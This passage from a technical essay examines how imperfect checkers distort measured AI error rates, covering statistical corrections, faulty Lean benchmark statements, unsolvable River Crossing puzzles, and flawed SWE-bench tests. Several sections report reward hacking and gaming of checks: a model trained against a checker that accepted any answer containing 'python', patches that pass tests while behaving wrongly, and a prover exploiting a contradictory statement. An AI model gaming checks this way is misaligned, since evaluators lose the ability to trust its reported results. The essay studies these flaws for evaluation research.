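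Because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out, a checker can make many mistakes and still give about the right rate. Ravikumar used a language model to match recommended titles to catalogue entries and compared its decisions with a person's on 201 titles. The model wrongly accepted 8 titles and wrongly rejected 16, so its 24 mistakes shifted the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. A common fuzzy-matching rule mostly made the mistake of accepting titles that weren't in the catalogue. It counted 6% of the Amazon titles in the sample as missing, while the person found 51% missing.

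### When invalid outputs are rare

The better the model, the more valid outputs there are for the checker to reject by mistake. With *a* at 1% and *r* at 10%, the rejections look like this:

| True invalid rate | Rejection rate | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.8% | 29% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 66% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 10.1% | 99% |

Suppose a checker rejects every invalid output but also wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of valid ones. If *r* is 10%, a model that improves from 5% invalid outputs to 1% has cut its errors by four-fifths, but its rejection rate falls only from 14.5% to 10.9%. As the true rate approaches zero, the rejection rate approaches *r* and mostly reflects the checker's errors rather than the model's. At a true rate of 5%, most rejected outputs are valid once *r* exceeds about 5.3%.

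When few outputs are invalid, false acceptances affect the measured rate much less than false rejections do. If 5% of outputs are invalid and the checker accepts a fifth of them, the measured rate falls by one percentage point. Rejecting a fifth of the valid outputs would add 19 points.

### The uncertainty of a corrected rate

Evaluators usually have to estimate *a* and *r* from outputs that people have checked by hand. If they check m<sub>i</sub> invalid and m<sub>v</sub> valid outputs, and run the checker on n others, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

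√( q(1 − q)/n + h²·a(1 − a)/m<sub>i</sub> + (1 − h)²·r(1 − r)/m<sub>v</sub> ) / (1 − a − r).

The three terms under the root come from uncertainty in the rejection rate, in *a* and in *r*. Dividing by 1 − *a* − *r*, called Youden's J, then magnifies the combined uncertainty. A perfect checker has a J of 1, and a checker that rejects valid and invalid outputs equally often has a J of 0, which makes the correction impossible.

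In the running example, suppose n is 1,000 and people have checked 100 invalid and 100 valid outputs by hand. The rejection rate of 14.5% has a 95% margin of about 2 percentage points. The corrected rate of 5% has a margin of nearly 7 points, so it can hardly be distinguished from zero. Almost all of that margin comes from uncertainty in *r*. Running the checker on a million more outputs would only reduce the margin to about 6 points, but checking 1,000 valid outputs by hand instead of 100 would reduce it to about 3.

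The HIV example has the same weakness. Its corrected prevalence of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points, mostly because the validation study included only 32 uninfected people. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) shows that even a very large survey doesn't remove this weakness. In a Spanish survey of 61,075 people, about 5% tested positive for past COVID-19 infection. The test detected an estimated 82.1% of infections, and its estimated specificity (the share of uninfected people who test negative) was 100%, with a confidence interval extending down to 96.5%. The formula gives a prevalence of 6.1% if the specificity is 100% and 1.9% if it is 96.5%.

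The correction can also produce impossible values. The corrected rate is negative if the observed rejection rate, *q*, is below the estimate of *r*. This happened with three of Ravikumar's four film results, for which the hand-checked sample contained only three titles missing from the catalogue. A negative rate can result from chance or from estimating *r* on outputs unlike the ones under test. The formula also can't correct the rate when a checker misses every defect. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which an automatic judge flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. Because *q* is zero for that batch, the corrected rate can't be above zero, whatever the values of *a* and *r*.

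When hallucinations are rare, counting by hand may be better than using the correction. Checking 200 randomly chosen outputs by hand would estimate a true rate of 5% to within about 3 points, compared with 7 points in the example. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth using, given a fixed number of hand-checked outputs and an unlimited number scored by the automatic judge. If the judge errs 5% of the time in each direction, then by their formula, the correction is better only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%.

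An evaluator can also combine hand checks with the checker's results, using prediction-powered inference. This method starts with the invalid rate in the hand-checked sample, then adds a multiple of the difference between the checker's rejection rate on the other outputs and its rejection rate on that sample. The multiple is smaller when the checker is less informative, so a useless checker does little harm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found methods of this kind more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

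### Random and systematic errors

These calculations treat *a* and *r* as fixed properties of the checker, which is reasonable if its errors are random. Gupta and Joshi, who take the distinction from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the output is valid. An error is systematic if it depends on something else about the output, such as its format or a particular word. *MathConstraint* reports a systematic error in which a filter in a graph program rejected valid graphs that were not in a standard form.

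Systematic errors can reverse a ranking. Imagine a grader that rejects every correct answer written as a fraction, accepts all other correct answers, and wrongly accepts 1% of invalid ones. Model A writes 12% of its correct answers as fractions, and model B writes 2%. The grader is the same, but its false rejection rate is 12% for one model and 2% for the other:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
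| True invalid rate | 4% | 8% |
| False rejection rate | 12% | 2% |
| Rejection rate | 15.5% | 9.8% |
| Corrected with the model's own rate | 4% | 8% |
| Corrected with the average rate of 7% | 9.2% | 3.0% |

Model A is twice as good as model B but looks much worse. Correcting both rates with the average false rejection rate leaves the order wrong and widens the gap from 5.7 to 6.2 points, because the correction subtracts the same amount from both rates and then divides them by a number less than one. Readers may trust the new rates more than the raw ones because they have been corrected.

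Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and a third, Mistral Large, judged the answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting with separate error rates for each model gave a difference near zero, but with an interval from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap, at about 15 points. A good exact checker has a much higher J than this judge, so its distortions should be smaller, but they arise in the same way.

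A checker's error rates can also differ between tasks. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which a model-based checker with no answer key rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Error rates measured on the easy problems would be no use for correcting results on the hard ones.

Repeating a question doesn't average out a checker's systematic error, since the model may write its answer as a fraction every time. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, with eight answers to each question, found that a rule-based checker's failures had a correlation of 0.53 within a question. Part of this correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions. If it is taken at face value, 800 answers in groups of eight would be about as informative about the checker's errors as 170 independent answers.

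Training a model against a checker makes the checker's systematic errors more common. In a controlled experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python". A model trained with it answered 0.6% of arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. An evaluator who measured the first model with the same faulty checker would probably see very few rejections. An audit of the checker before training would have missed the error, because answers containing "python" were still uncommon. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* warns that summary figures such as the overall error rate or J don't reveal systematic errors.

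For these reasons, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker's errors on the model's own outputs, and measuring them again after training. Fiedler recommends reporting the error rates and J for every model in a comparison, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between models.

With an exact checker, an evaluator can estimate each model's true rate by reading a random sample of its rejected outputs and a random sample of its accepted ones. The true rate is the rejection rate times the share of rejected outputs that are invalid, plus the acceptance rate times the share of accepted outputs that are invalid. In a sample of 100 rejected outputs from model A, about 26 would be invalid, which gives 15.5% × 0.26, or about 4%. The accepted outputs need a larger sample. Even if all 100 outputs in a sample were valid, the Wilson interval for their invalid rate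 would reach 3.7%, which could add another 3 percentage points to the estimated true rate.

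## Whether the formal specification says what was asked

A checker compares an output with a specification, the formal version of what someone asked for. If the specification is wrong, even a checker without bugs will give wrong verdicts.

In the exam problem, suppose the registrar leaves the clash C–D off the list. A checker that applies the list correctly then accepts 18 schedules, 6 of them invalid. A model that produced each of the 18 equally often would have a measured invalid rate of 0% and a true rate of 33%. Testing the checker against the list won't reveal the fault, because the fault is in the list. To find it, someone has to compare the list with the students' registrations.

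The registrar can also make the list too strict. If she adds a clash between A and D that doesn't exist, D can only share a slot with B, and the checker rejects 6 of the 12 valid schedules. If she also adds a clash between B and D, all four exams clash with one another, so nothing fits into three slots and every schedule fails, however good the model is.

Whether the model has hallucinated depends on which list it received. If the prompt has the full list and only the checker's copy lacks C–D, a model that puts C and D together has made an error that the checker misses. If the prompt lacks C–D too, a model that puts them together has still met every constraint it was given. Its statement that "there are no clashes" is then correct according to the list, even though the registrar's mistake has left at least one student with a clash.

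### What a proof checker certifies

Mathematics has some of the best-documented cases. Theorem-proving benchmarks consist of competition and textbook problems translated into formal statements in Lean. A model tries to prove each statement, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five of these benchmarks in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. They explain that, barring bugs in the proof checker, the kernel certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem or that the original problem was correct.

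They sort the faults by origin. Most arise in translation, when someone drops a condition, translates only part of a question, chooses the wrong kind of number or overlooks one of Lean's conventions. Others are loopholes in the evaluation that let a model pass without a real proof. A third group comes from age and poor sources. Lean and its library change quickly, so a statement may stop compiling or change its meaning, and several corrected copies of a benchmark may circulate at once. Researchers use at least five versions of miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, and their papers often don't say which.

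One ProverBench problem was wrong before anyone translated it, so even a perfect translation would be false. The problem gives the general integer solution of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)<sup>n</sup>, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1, that means x = 2 and u = 1, so y = 5. The left side of the equation is then 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula swaps x and u. For n = 1, it gives x = 1, u = 2 and y = 4, and both sides equal 16.

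### Weak, false and empty statements

Leaving something out of a formal statement usually makes the problem easier. One problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and determine when equality holds. Some Lean versions contain only the inequality, so a model gets full credit without doing the second part. Another problem, about groups with 312 elements, calls for a prime number p with a certain property. The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime, so p = 1 satisfies it trivially.

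Other faults make a true statement false. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A problem in the FormalMath benchmark defines two sets:

- M contains the numbers a² + 1, for positive whole numbers a.
- N contains the numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers b.

The problem's answer is that M is contained in N, and that N also has the element 1, which M lacks. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, which changes N:

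| b | b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | The same expression in Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 6 | 17 | 17 |

For b = 1, Lean computes 1 − 4 = 0 and then adds 5. N loses the elements 1 and 2. M contains 2, so M is no longer contained in N, and no model can prove the statement. Division can cause a similar error. In one problem, the correct answer is the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. With natural numbers, Lean rounds 1/2 down to 0 and n/9 down to a whole number, so the smallest n becomes 9.

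A statement can also be vacuous, which means that its assumptions contradict one another. In the exam problem with two slots, no valid schedule exists, so the claim "every valid schedule puts exam A in slot 1" is true. "Every valid schedule puts exam A in slot 2" is true for the same reason. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a proof of a vacuous statement shows nothing about its conclusion.

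An early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, contained a vacuous statement. The problem is about an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats every N letters, where N is the smallest such number and is larger than 2<sup>n</sup>. The translator expressed "smallest" by assuming that no natural number below N is a period of the word. This assumption is false because 0 is below N and counts as a period of every word, since shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. A model found the contradiction and proved the theorem in a few lines, without reasoning about the words in the problem. The kernel correctly accepted the proof. Restricting the assumption to positive numbers below N repairs the statement.

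### Counting the defects

To search for such faults on a large scale, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that scan Lean statements for known hazards. When a statement contains a division, for example, the program tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero, and raises a warning if it fails. The programs ran on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in all, and produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 are certified defects, including statements with a concrete counterexample, statements with contradictory assumptions, and axioms, which Lean accepts without proof and a model could cite.

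Dividing either number by 10,318 would not give an error rate. The total counts many problems more than once. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements split differently, and each contributes the same 74 findings. One statement can also trigger several warnings, and ProverBench has 370 findings for 325 problems. Half of the certified defects (199 of 398) are axioms in ProverBench. Many of the warnings are harmless. When the researchers labelled 55 of them by hand, 13 were false alarms.

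The programs also miss many defects because they can't check whether a statement means the same thing as the original problem. They certified five defects in the original ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems. A separate audit, Ground False, judged 204 of 367 ProofNet statements unfaithful to their sources. The two audits may have used different Lean versions of the benchmark, but that would hardly explain such a large gap.

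Defective statements can move a model's score in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects, all impossible to prove as written, and corrected them by hand. Two small provers had solved none of the originals, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three of the corrected versions and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. With only 20 problems, the 95% Wilson interval for three successes runs from 5% to 36%, but the direction is certain because an impossible problem can only lower a score. Repairing statements that were too weak had the opposite effect, and the provers' pass rates were lower on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, than on the original. A benchmark with both kinds of fault may give about the right score because the errors partly cancel.

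### River Crossing

In one widely discussed case, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on some puzzles that had no solution. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four kinds of puzzle whose size could be varied. In one of them, River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. The model lists who is in the boat on each trip, and a simulator checks the list. The boat held two people when there were two or three actor-agent pairs, and three people when there were more.

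The models did badly, and the first version of the study reported scores for puzzles with six or more pairs, which are impossible to solve with three seats. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed this out within days and recommended checking that a puzzle has a solution before scoring models on it. Lawsen credits most of this reply to the model Claude Opus.

The simulator correctly rejected every list of trips for six pairs, because any such list either breaks a rule or leaves someone behind. The error was in the specification, which assumed that a solution existed. The researchers asked how the group should cross, required a list of trips, and filtered out answers in the wrong format. An answer of "impossible" could be marked wrong or excluded from the data, but it could not be marked correct. Lawsen goes further and writes that models received zero for correctly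 recognising unsolvable problems. He gives no examples, so it is unclear how often that happened.

A solver could have checked in advance whether the puzzle with six pairs has a solution. Each of the 12 people is on one bank or the other, and so is the boat, so there are at most 2<sup>13</sup> = 8,192 arrangements. The solver can start with everyone on the left bank, follow every permitted trip and stop when no new arrangements appear. If it never reaches the arrangement with everyone on the right bank, there is no solution. The forum essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* calls it a classic blunder to overlook mundane explanations of a test result in favour of the grand hypothesis under test.

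Shojaee and colleagues later restricted their River Crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs. They say the puzzle changes character at six or more pairs, where the best boat has four seats, but they don't say that the original puzzles were impossible. They maintain that their main finding stands because most of the models already failed at three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 trips. This is a fair point, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule after about four trips, although it could almost always solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, with five disks and 31 moves.

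Not all models of the time failed at three pairs. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. A two-seat boat can take up to three pairs across, a three-seat boat up to five, and a four-seat boat any number. They ran each puzzle ten times. Gemini had little trouble with two or four seats, and reliably took 100 pairs across with four. It did worst with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat.

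The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds because, with four seats, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays beside their own agent, so no rule is broken. Repeating this 98 times and then taking the last two pairs across solves the puzzle in 197 trips. With five pairs and three seats, no such routine exists, and the model has to search. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, even among solvable puzzles.

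The Tower of Hanoi results have held up better. Lawsen argued that the models failed on large towers because the full list of moves was too long to write out. He estimated 10 tokens per move, which would let a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens list the moves for about 12 disks. The models in the Apple study began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within that limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all of them succeeded, though he ran few trials. Writing such a program is a different task from carrying out the moves without an error, so a model's score on one is weak evidence of how well it would do on the other.

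The Apple study also has a milder mismatch between its prompt and its scoring. In Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the prompt required the shortest sequence of moves, but the simulator accepted any sequence that worked. Finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard, while finding one that works is easy, so a model that followed the prompt literally was attempting a much harder problem than the one it was scored on.

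Researchers have since given River Crossing and eight other puzzles to newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* reports high accuracy on small problems and a rapid, often abrupt drop beyond a size that varies by puzzle. Its version of River Crossing applies the safety rule only to the two banks, not to the boat, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Apple's. The puzzle descriptions include a condition for when Water Jug can be solved, but none for River Crossing. A collapse at larger sizes is therefore informative only if someone has confirmed that those puzzles can be solved.

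### Reference answers for database questions

Text-to-SQL benchmarks test whether a model can turn an English question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. An annotator writes a reference query for each question, and the checker runs it and the model's query on the same database and compares the results. The reference query is in effect the specification, and annotators make mistakes in it.

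Suppose the question is "How many students are taking exam C?" and the annotator's query counts the rows in the table of registrations. Two students have registered twice, so the query returns 42 when the answer is 40. The checker then rejects a model that counts each student once and passes one that makes the same mistake as the annotator. On a database without double registrations, both queries return the same number, so comparing their results doesn't reveal the error.

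Some questions have no single right answer. "Which is the longest exam?" could refer to the time allowed or to the number of questions, and the reference query follows whichever reading the annotator had in mind. If 10% of the reference queries were wrong or arbitrary, a flawless model could fail up to 10% of the questions. A model trained on data from the same annotators might learn their habits and score higher than the flawless model.

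### From prose to logic

The benchmarks above have one specification per task, which someone can read in advance. Some newer systems write specifications as they go. A language model translates a set of rules and a chatbot's answer into logical formulas, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules or contradicts them. The translation can be wrong even though the solver's check is exact.

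Take the rule "Students may resit if they failed or missed the exam and have a doctor's note." It can mean either of two things:

- failed OR (missed AND note)
- (failed OR missed) AND note

A student who failed and has no note may resit under the first formula but not under the second. If a chatbot tells this student "yes, you may resit", the solver accepts or rejects that answer depending on where the translator put the brackets. Either verdict is correct for its formula, and only whoever wrote the rule can say which formula matches what the rule was meant to say.

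Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks let a company that runs a chatbot supply a document, such as a leave policy, which the service converts into logical rules that the company can inspect and edit. The service must also translate each of the chatbot's answers into logic before a solver can test it. Although people can review the rules once, they can't check the translation of every answer.

When Amazon released the service in August 2025, it advertised verification accuracy of "up to 99%". "Up to" describes the best case, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate false acceptances from false rejections. Even if both rates were 1%, the service would reject 5.9% of the answers from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time, and about one in six of those rejections would be a mistake. A company would need both rates, measured on its own documents and customers' questions, to know how far to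 trust a verdict.

### Checking a translation

Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, describe a way of testing translations into Lean. They are formalising the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a standard reference work with 8,833 numbered equations, and use several checks on each statement:

- A language model compares the Lean statement directly with the source.
- A second model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the comments in the code, and another compares this English version with the source.
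- Where possible, a program evaluates both sides of the equation at sample points.
- Once a proof exists, another program looks for signs that the statement is vacuous.

In the last check, the program replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and runs the same proof again. A real proof should now fail, because it was about the original conclusion. If the proof still works, it never used the conclusion, and the assumptions probably contradict one another.

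This check caught an error that every language-model judge in the study had missed. The source lists certain zeros of a function (points where its value is zero) in order of their distance from the origin. The Lean statement ordered them by their real part (horizontal coordinate) and assumed that the list was complete. But the function has zeros arbitrarily close to the vertical axis, so whichever zero comes first in the list, another lies to its left, and no complete list in that order can exist. The back-translation had passed, presumably because the English version read almost the same as the source.

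The numerical check found a different kind of error in Beyond Compilation, a set of graduate-level problems. The source states that for any suitable function there is a constant C such that a certain error is at most C|z|<sup>m+1</sup>, for every m and every z of size at most 1. For the exponential function and m = 1, the error is |z|, so the claim becomes |z| ≤ C|z|². This requires C to be at least 100 at z = 0.01 and at least 1,000 at z = 0.001, and the requirement grows without limit as z approaches 0, so no single constant works. The Lean translation faithfully reproduced the mistake, so the judges that compared it with the source approved it.

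Mei and Douglas measured how many of the statements a method accepts are wrong, and how many correct ones it flags. They compared their method with others, including a single call to GPT-5.5. FLMF is their own set of statements, some with planted errors.

| | FLMF | Beyond Compilation | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements among those accepted, all checks | 4.8% | 1.9% | 9.2% |
| Wrong statements among those accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | 15.7% | 4.4% | 14.8% |
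| Correct statements flagged, all checks | 45.1% | 38.4% | 14.7% |
| Correct statements flagged, GPT-5.5 alone | 17.6% | 11.4% | 8.0% |

The first two rows depend heavily on the share of statements in a dataset that are wrong, which in FLMF is 289 of 471. The combined checks accepted 5 of those 289, so in the notation for checker errors, *a* is about 1.7%, while *r* is 45.1%. At the same rates, if only 5% of the statements were wrong, about 0.2% of the accepted statements would be wrong, but somebody would still have to look at the nearly half of correct statements that the checks flagged.

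Some of the apparent false alarms are due to bad labels. When experts reviewed the flagged items that Beyond Compilation labels as correct, they found that 61 had real defects and only 35 were false alarms. Most of the 61 had errors in the source, not in the translation. The experts also found 205 defects in RLM25, a set of 617 statements from research projects. That dataset has no labels, and Mei and Douglas had provisionally treated all its statements as correct.

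The numerical check can only test equations that a program can evaluate, and it can miss an error that affects a few isolated points. None of the checks reliably catches a Lean statement that covers a narrower range of cases than the source. The project has stated 1,326 equations in Lean and has complete proofs for 1,142, but only 641 statements have passed verification. Lean has therefore accepted proofs of at least 501 statements that may not match the source.

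### How far human review closes the gap

Experts can check the formal statements by reading them. A theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof, so if the kernel checks the proof, people need only check a few lines and the definitions those lines use. Ammanamanchi and colleagues call human review the gold standard, and their counts suggest that it helps. An early Lean 4 version of miniF2F had 13 certified defects, a later version of the same files had six, and a corrected release from the company Harmonic had none.

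However, human review also misses defects. ProofNet# still contains a certified defect after human correction, and MiniF2F-v2, which came from a detailed human audit, has eight certified defects in each of its two versions. A simple program can prove these defects exist, so the reviewers presumably missed subtler ones as well. An expert who knows what a theorem should say may read that meaning into the formal version, and conventions such as 2 − 3 = 0 are not visible in a statement.

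OpenAI's proof about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, received a great deal of expert attention. The computer-checked proof establishes that the pure form of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A kernel can't determine whether the formal definitions describe the theory physicists have in mind, so people have to judge that. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November 2026. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also objected that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on, something a proof checker can't detect. The theorem covers only half of the Millennium Prize problem. The other half asks for a proof of a "mass gap", which was still open in late November.

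This level of scrutiny is possible for one famous theorem, but FormalMath alone has 5,560 statements. For large collections, researchers increasingly have language models read the statements first. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' tests on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 with reasoning found 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its flags were right. Those results are good enough for using the model to decide what an expert should read first, but not for replacing the expert.

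Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, had AI agents do the whole review for a benchmark of 200 research problems. One agent compared each statement with its source, and a second looked for faults in how Lean would interpret it. After up to two rounds of repairs, both approved 139 statements outright, and at least one had minor reservations about the other 61. Yao and colleagues also ran Lean's standard automatic proof methods on every statement, which neither proved nor refuted any of them. This test is useful because a research problem that a routine method can settle has probably been mistranslated. For 75 of the 110 solved problems, the benchmark also has a complete Lean proof, which rules out an impossible statement but not one that is too weak.

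Trying to prove a formal statement can expose errors in it that reviewers overlook. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recount how Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from Harmonic, solved a formal version of problem 124 from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The proof was trivial because the formal version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed until then.

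An evaluator short on time can therefore use the models' results to choose which statements to review. Statements that a model proved unexpectedly quickly may be too weak or vacuous, and statements that every model failed to prove may be impossible to prove. To estimate how common faults are in the whole benchmark, though, the evaluator needs a random sample. If experts read 200 randomly chosen statements and find six faulty ones, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of faulty statements is 1.4% to 6.4%.

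## Whether the check covers the whole requirement

A specification can match what the user asked for while the check tests only part of it. The exam checker compares every pair on the list of clashes, so it misses none of them. Checks on programs are rarely this complete. Most programs accept more inputs than anyone could try, so a test suite tries only a sample. Other checks test a proxy, a property that is easier to test than the one the user cares about. For instance, a registry lookup shows that a package exists, but the user needs one that performs the required task.

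### Three tests and a wrong function

Suppose a user asks for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. A model writes:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The test suite has three cases: 2023 is not a leap year, 2024 is, and 2000 is. The function passes all three, but it wrongly classifies 1900 and 2100 as leap years. Although 2000 is a century year, the function gets it right without applying the century rule.

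The calendar repeats every 400 years, and the leap-year function is wrong for three years in each cycle. A test of three randomly chosen years would miss the mistake 98% of the time, and a test of a hundred would miss it 47% of the time. An evaluator would need about 400 random years for a 95% chance of finding it. Testing 400 consecutive years takes the same effort and is certain to find it, because it covers the whole cycle. An evaluator who knows the leap-year rule can find the mistake by testing only 1900.

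The function is right for more than 99% of years, but it is an invalid output because the user asked for a function that works for all years.

Programmers often judge a test suite by the share of a program's lines that it runs. Here a single test runs the only line that does anything. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that a test can run a line without checking the behaviour that is wrong. They argue that passing a test suite is evidence of correctness only to the extent that the tests cover the intended behaviour, expect the right results and run in the right environment.

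### Tests that accept too much or too little

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems from 2021, and HumanEval+ is a 2023 version with 80 times as many tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the largest drop in pass rates under the new tests was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on how many attempts a model had at each problem. Many wrong programs had therefore passed the original tests. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were also wrong.

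SWE-bench uses larger tasks from real software. The model receives a bug report or feature request from an open-source project and has to change the code. The checker then runs tests the model hasn't seen, which came with the developers' own fix, and other tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

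OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had re-examined 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), which is about 16% of the whole benchmark. They did not audit the other 362 tasks.

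Most of these flaws made the tests reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted only a particular implementation. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features the description didn't ask for. For example, one developer's change fixed three bugs, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

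A model can pass such tests if it remembers the developers' fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software. The false rejection rate *r* is therefore lower for a model that has memorised the fix than for an equally capable model that hasn't.

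The tests also accept wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found that on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the tests accepted at least one patch (a change to the code) that behaved differently from the correct fix. An earlier version of the study, which Gupta and Joshi cite, reported that a known-incorrect patch passed on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, but on three of those tasks the passing patches turned out to be the correct fix. With a stronger model searching for such patches, the figure was 57.8%. These percentages measure how many tasks have a gap in their tests that a determined search can find, not how often an ordinary passing patch is wrong.

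*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines ordinary passing patches. For each one, an AI agent lists the requirements in the prompt, writes tests for any that the patch may violate, and keeps only tests that the reference solution passes. A second agent removes tests of anything the prompt did not request. Across five benchmarks, 1,545 of 4,487 passing patches (34.4%) failed at least one remaining test. The share was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, even though DeepSWE's makers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid weak ones.

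One of the DeepSWE failures shows how tests can miss such errors. The task was to let programmers assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. One patch copies the values one at a time, which works when they come from another list. But if a programmer assigns the list [1, 2, 3] to itself in reverse, the patch overwrites the 3 before copying it, and the result is [1, 2, 1]. The official tests only assigned values from separate lists.

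It is unclear how reliable the 43.5% figure is. Rajan also had a model review 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches from a public leaderboard, and it judged only 12 (0.9%) wrong. The two studies covered different submissions and used different methods, but a gap this wide suggests that they also used different standards for how much a prompt requires. A cheaper version of the TestJack audit runs tests written for one patch on every other patch for the same task. The full audit flagged only about half of the patches that this version flagged.

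TestJack examines only patches that passed the tests, so its corrections always raise the invalid rate. On SWE-bench Verified, the official tests rejected 195 of 1,000 patches, and the 61 that TestJack flagged would raise the invalid rate from 19.5% to 25.6%. But OpenAI's audit implies that some of the 195 were valid. If 61 of them were, the two kinds of error would cancel out, and the original rate would be correct even though the tests misjudged 122 patches.

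OpenAI first recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the flagged tasks. One removed task asked for a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests covered only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stored or returned anything passed.

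Claude Opus 5 passes 638 of the 642 tasks in the new version (99.4%). Any further errors are among those 638 accepted patches, and Rajan found that the checks for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in this version still accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference. At this pass rate, an evaluator learns more from reading the accepted patches than from counting the four rejections.

### Package names a year later

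A registry lookup can compare a name with every package on the list, so it doesn't depend on a sample. But it tests only whether the package exists. If a program needs to read dates and the model imports a real package for drawing charts, the name passes.

Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, note that the Ruby registry has a package called langchain that does not appear to come from the LangChain project, whose official Ruby package is langchainrb. They also mention arangodb, a package that a security engineer registered as a harmless placeholder. Its description warns readers that they may have taken the name from ChatGPT without checking it. A check that only looks up whether a name exists would accept both.

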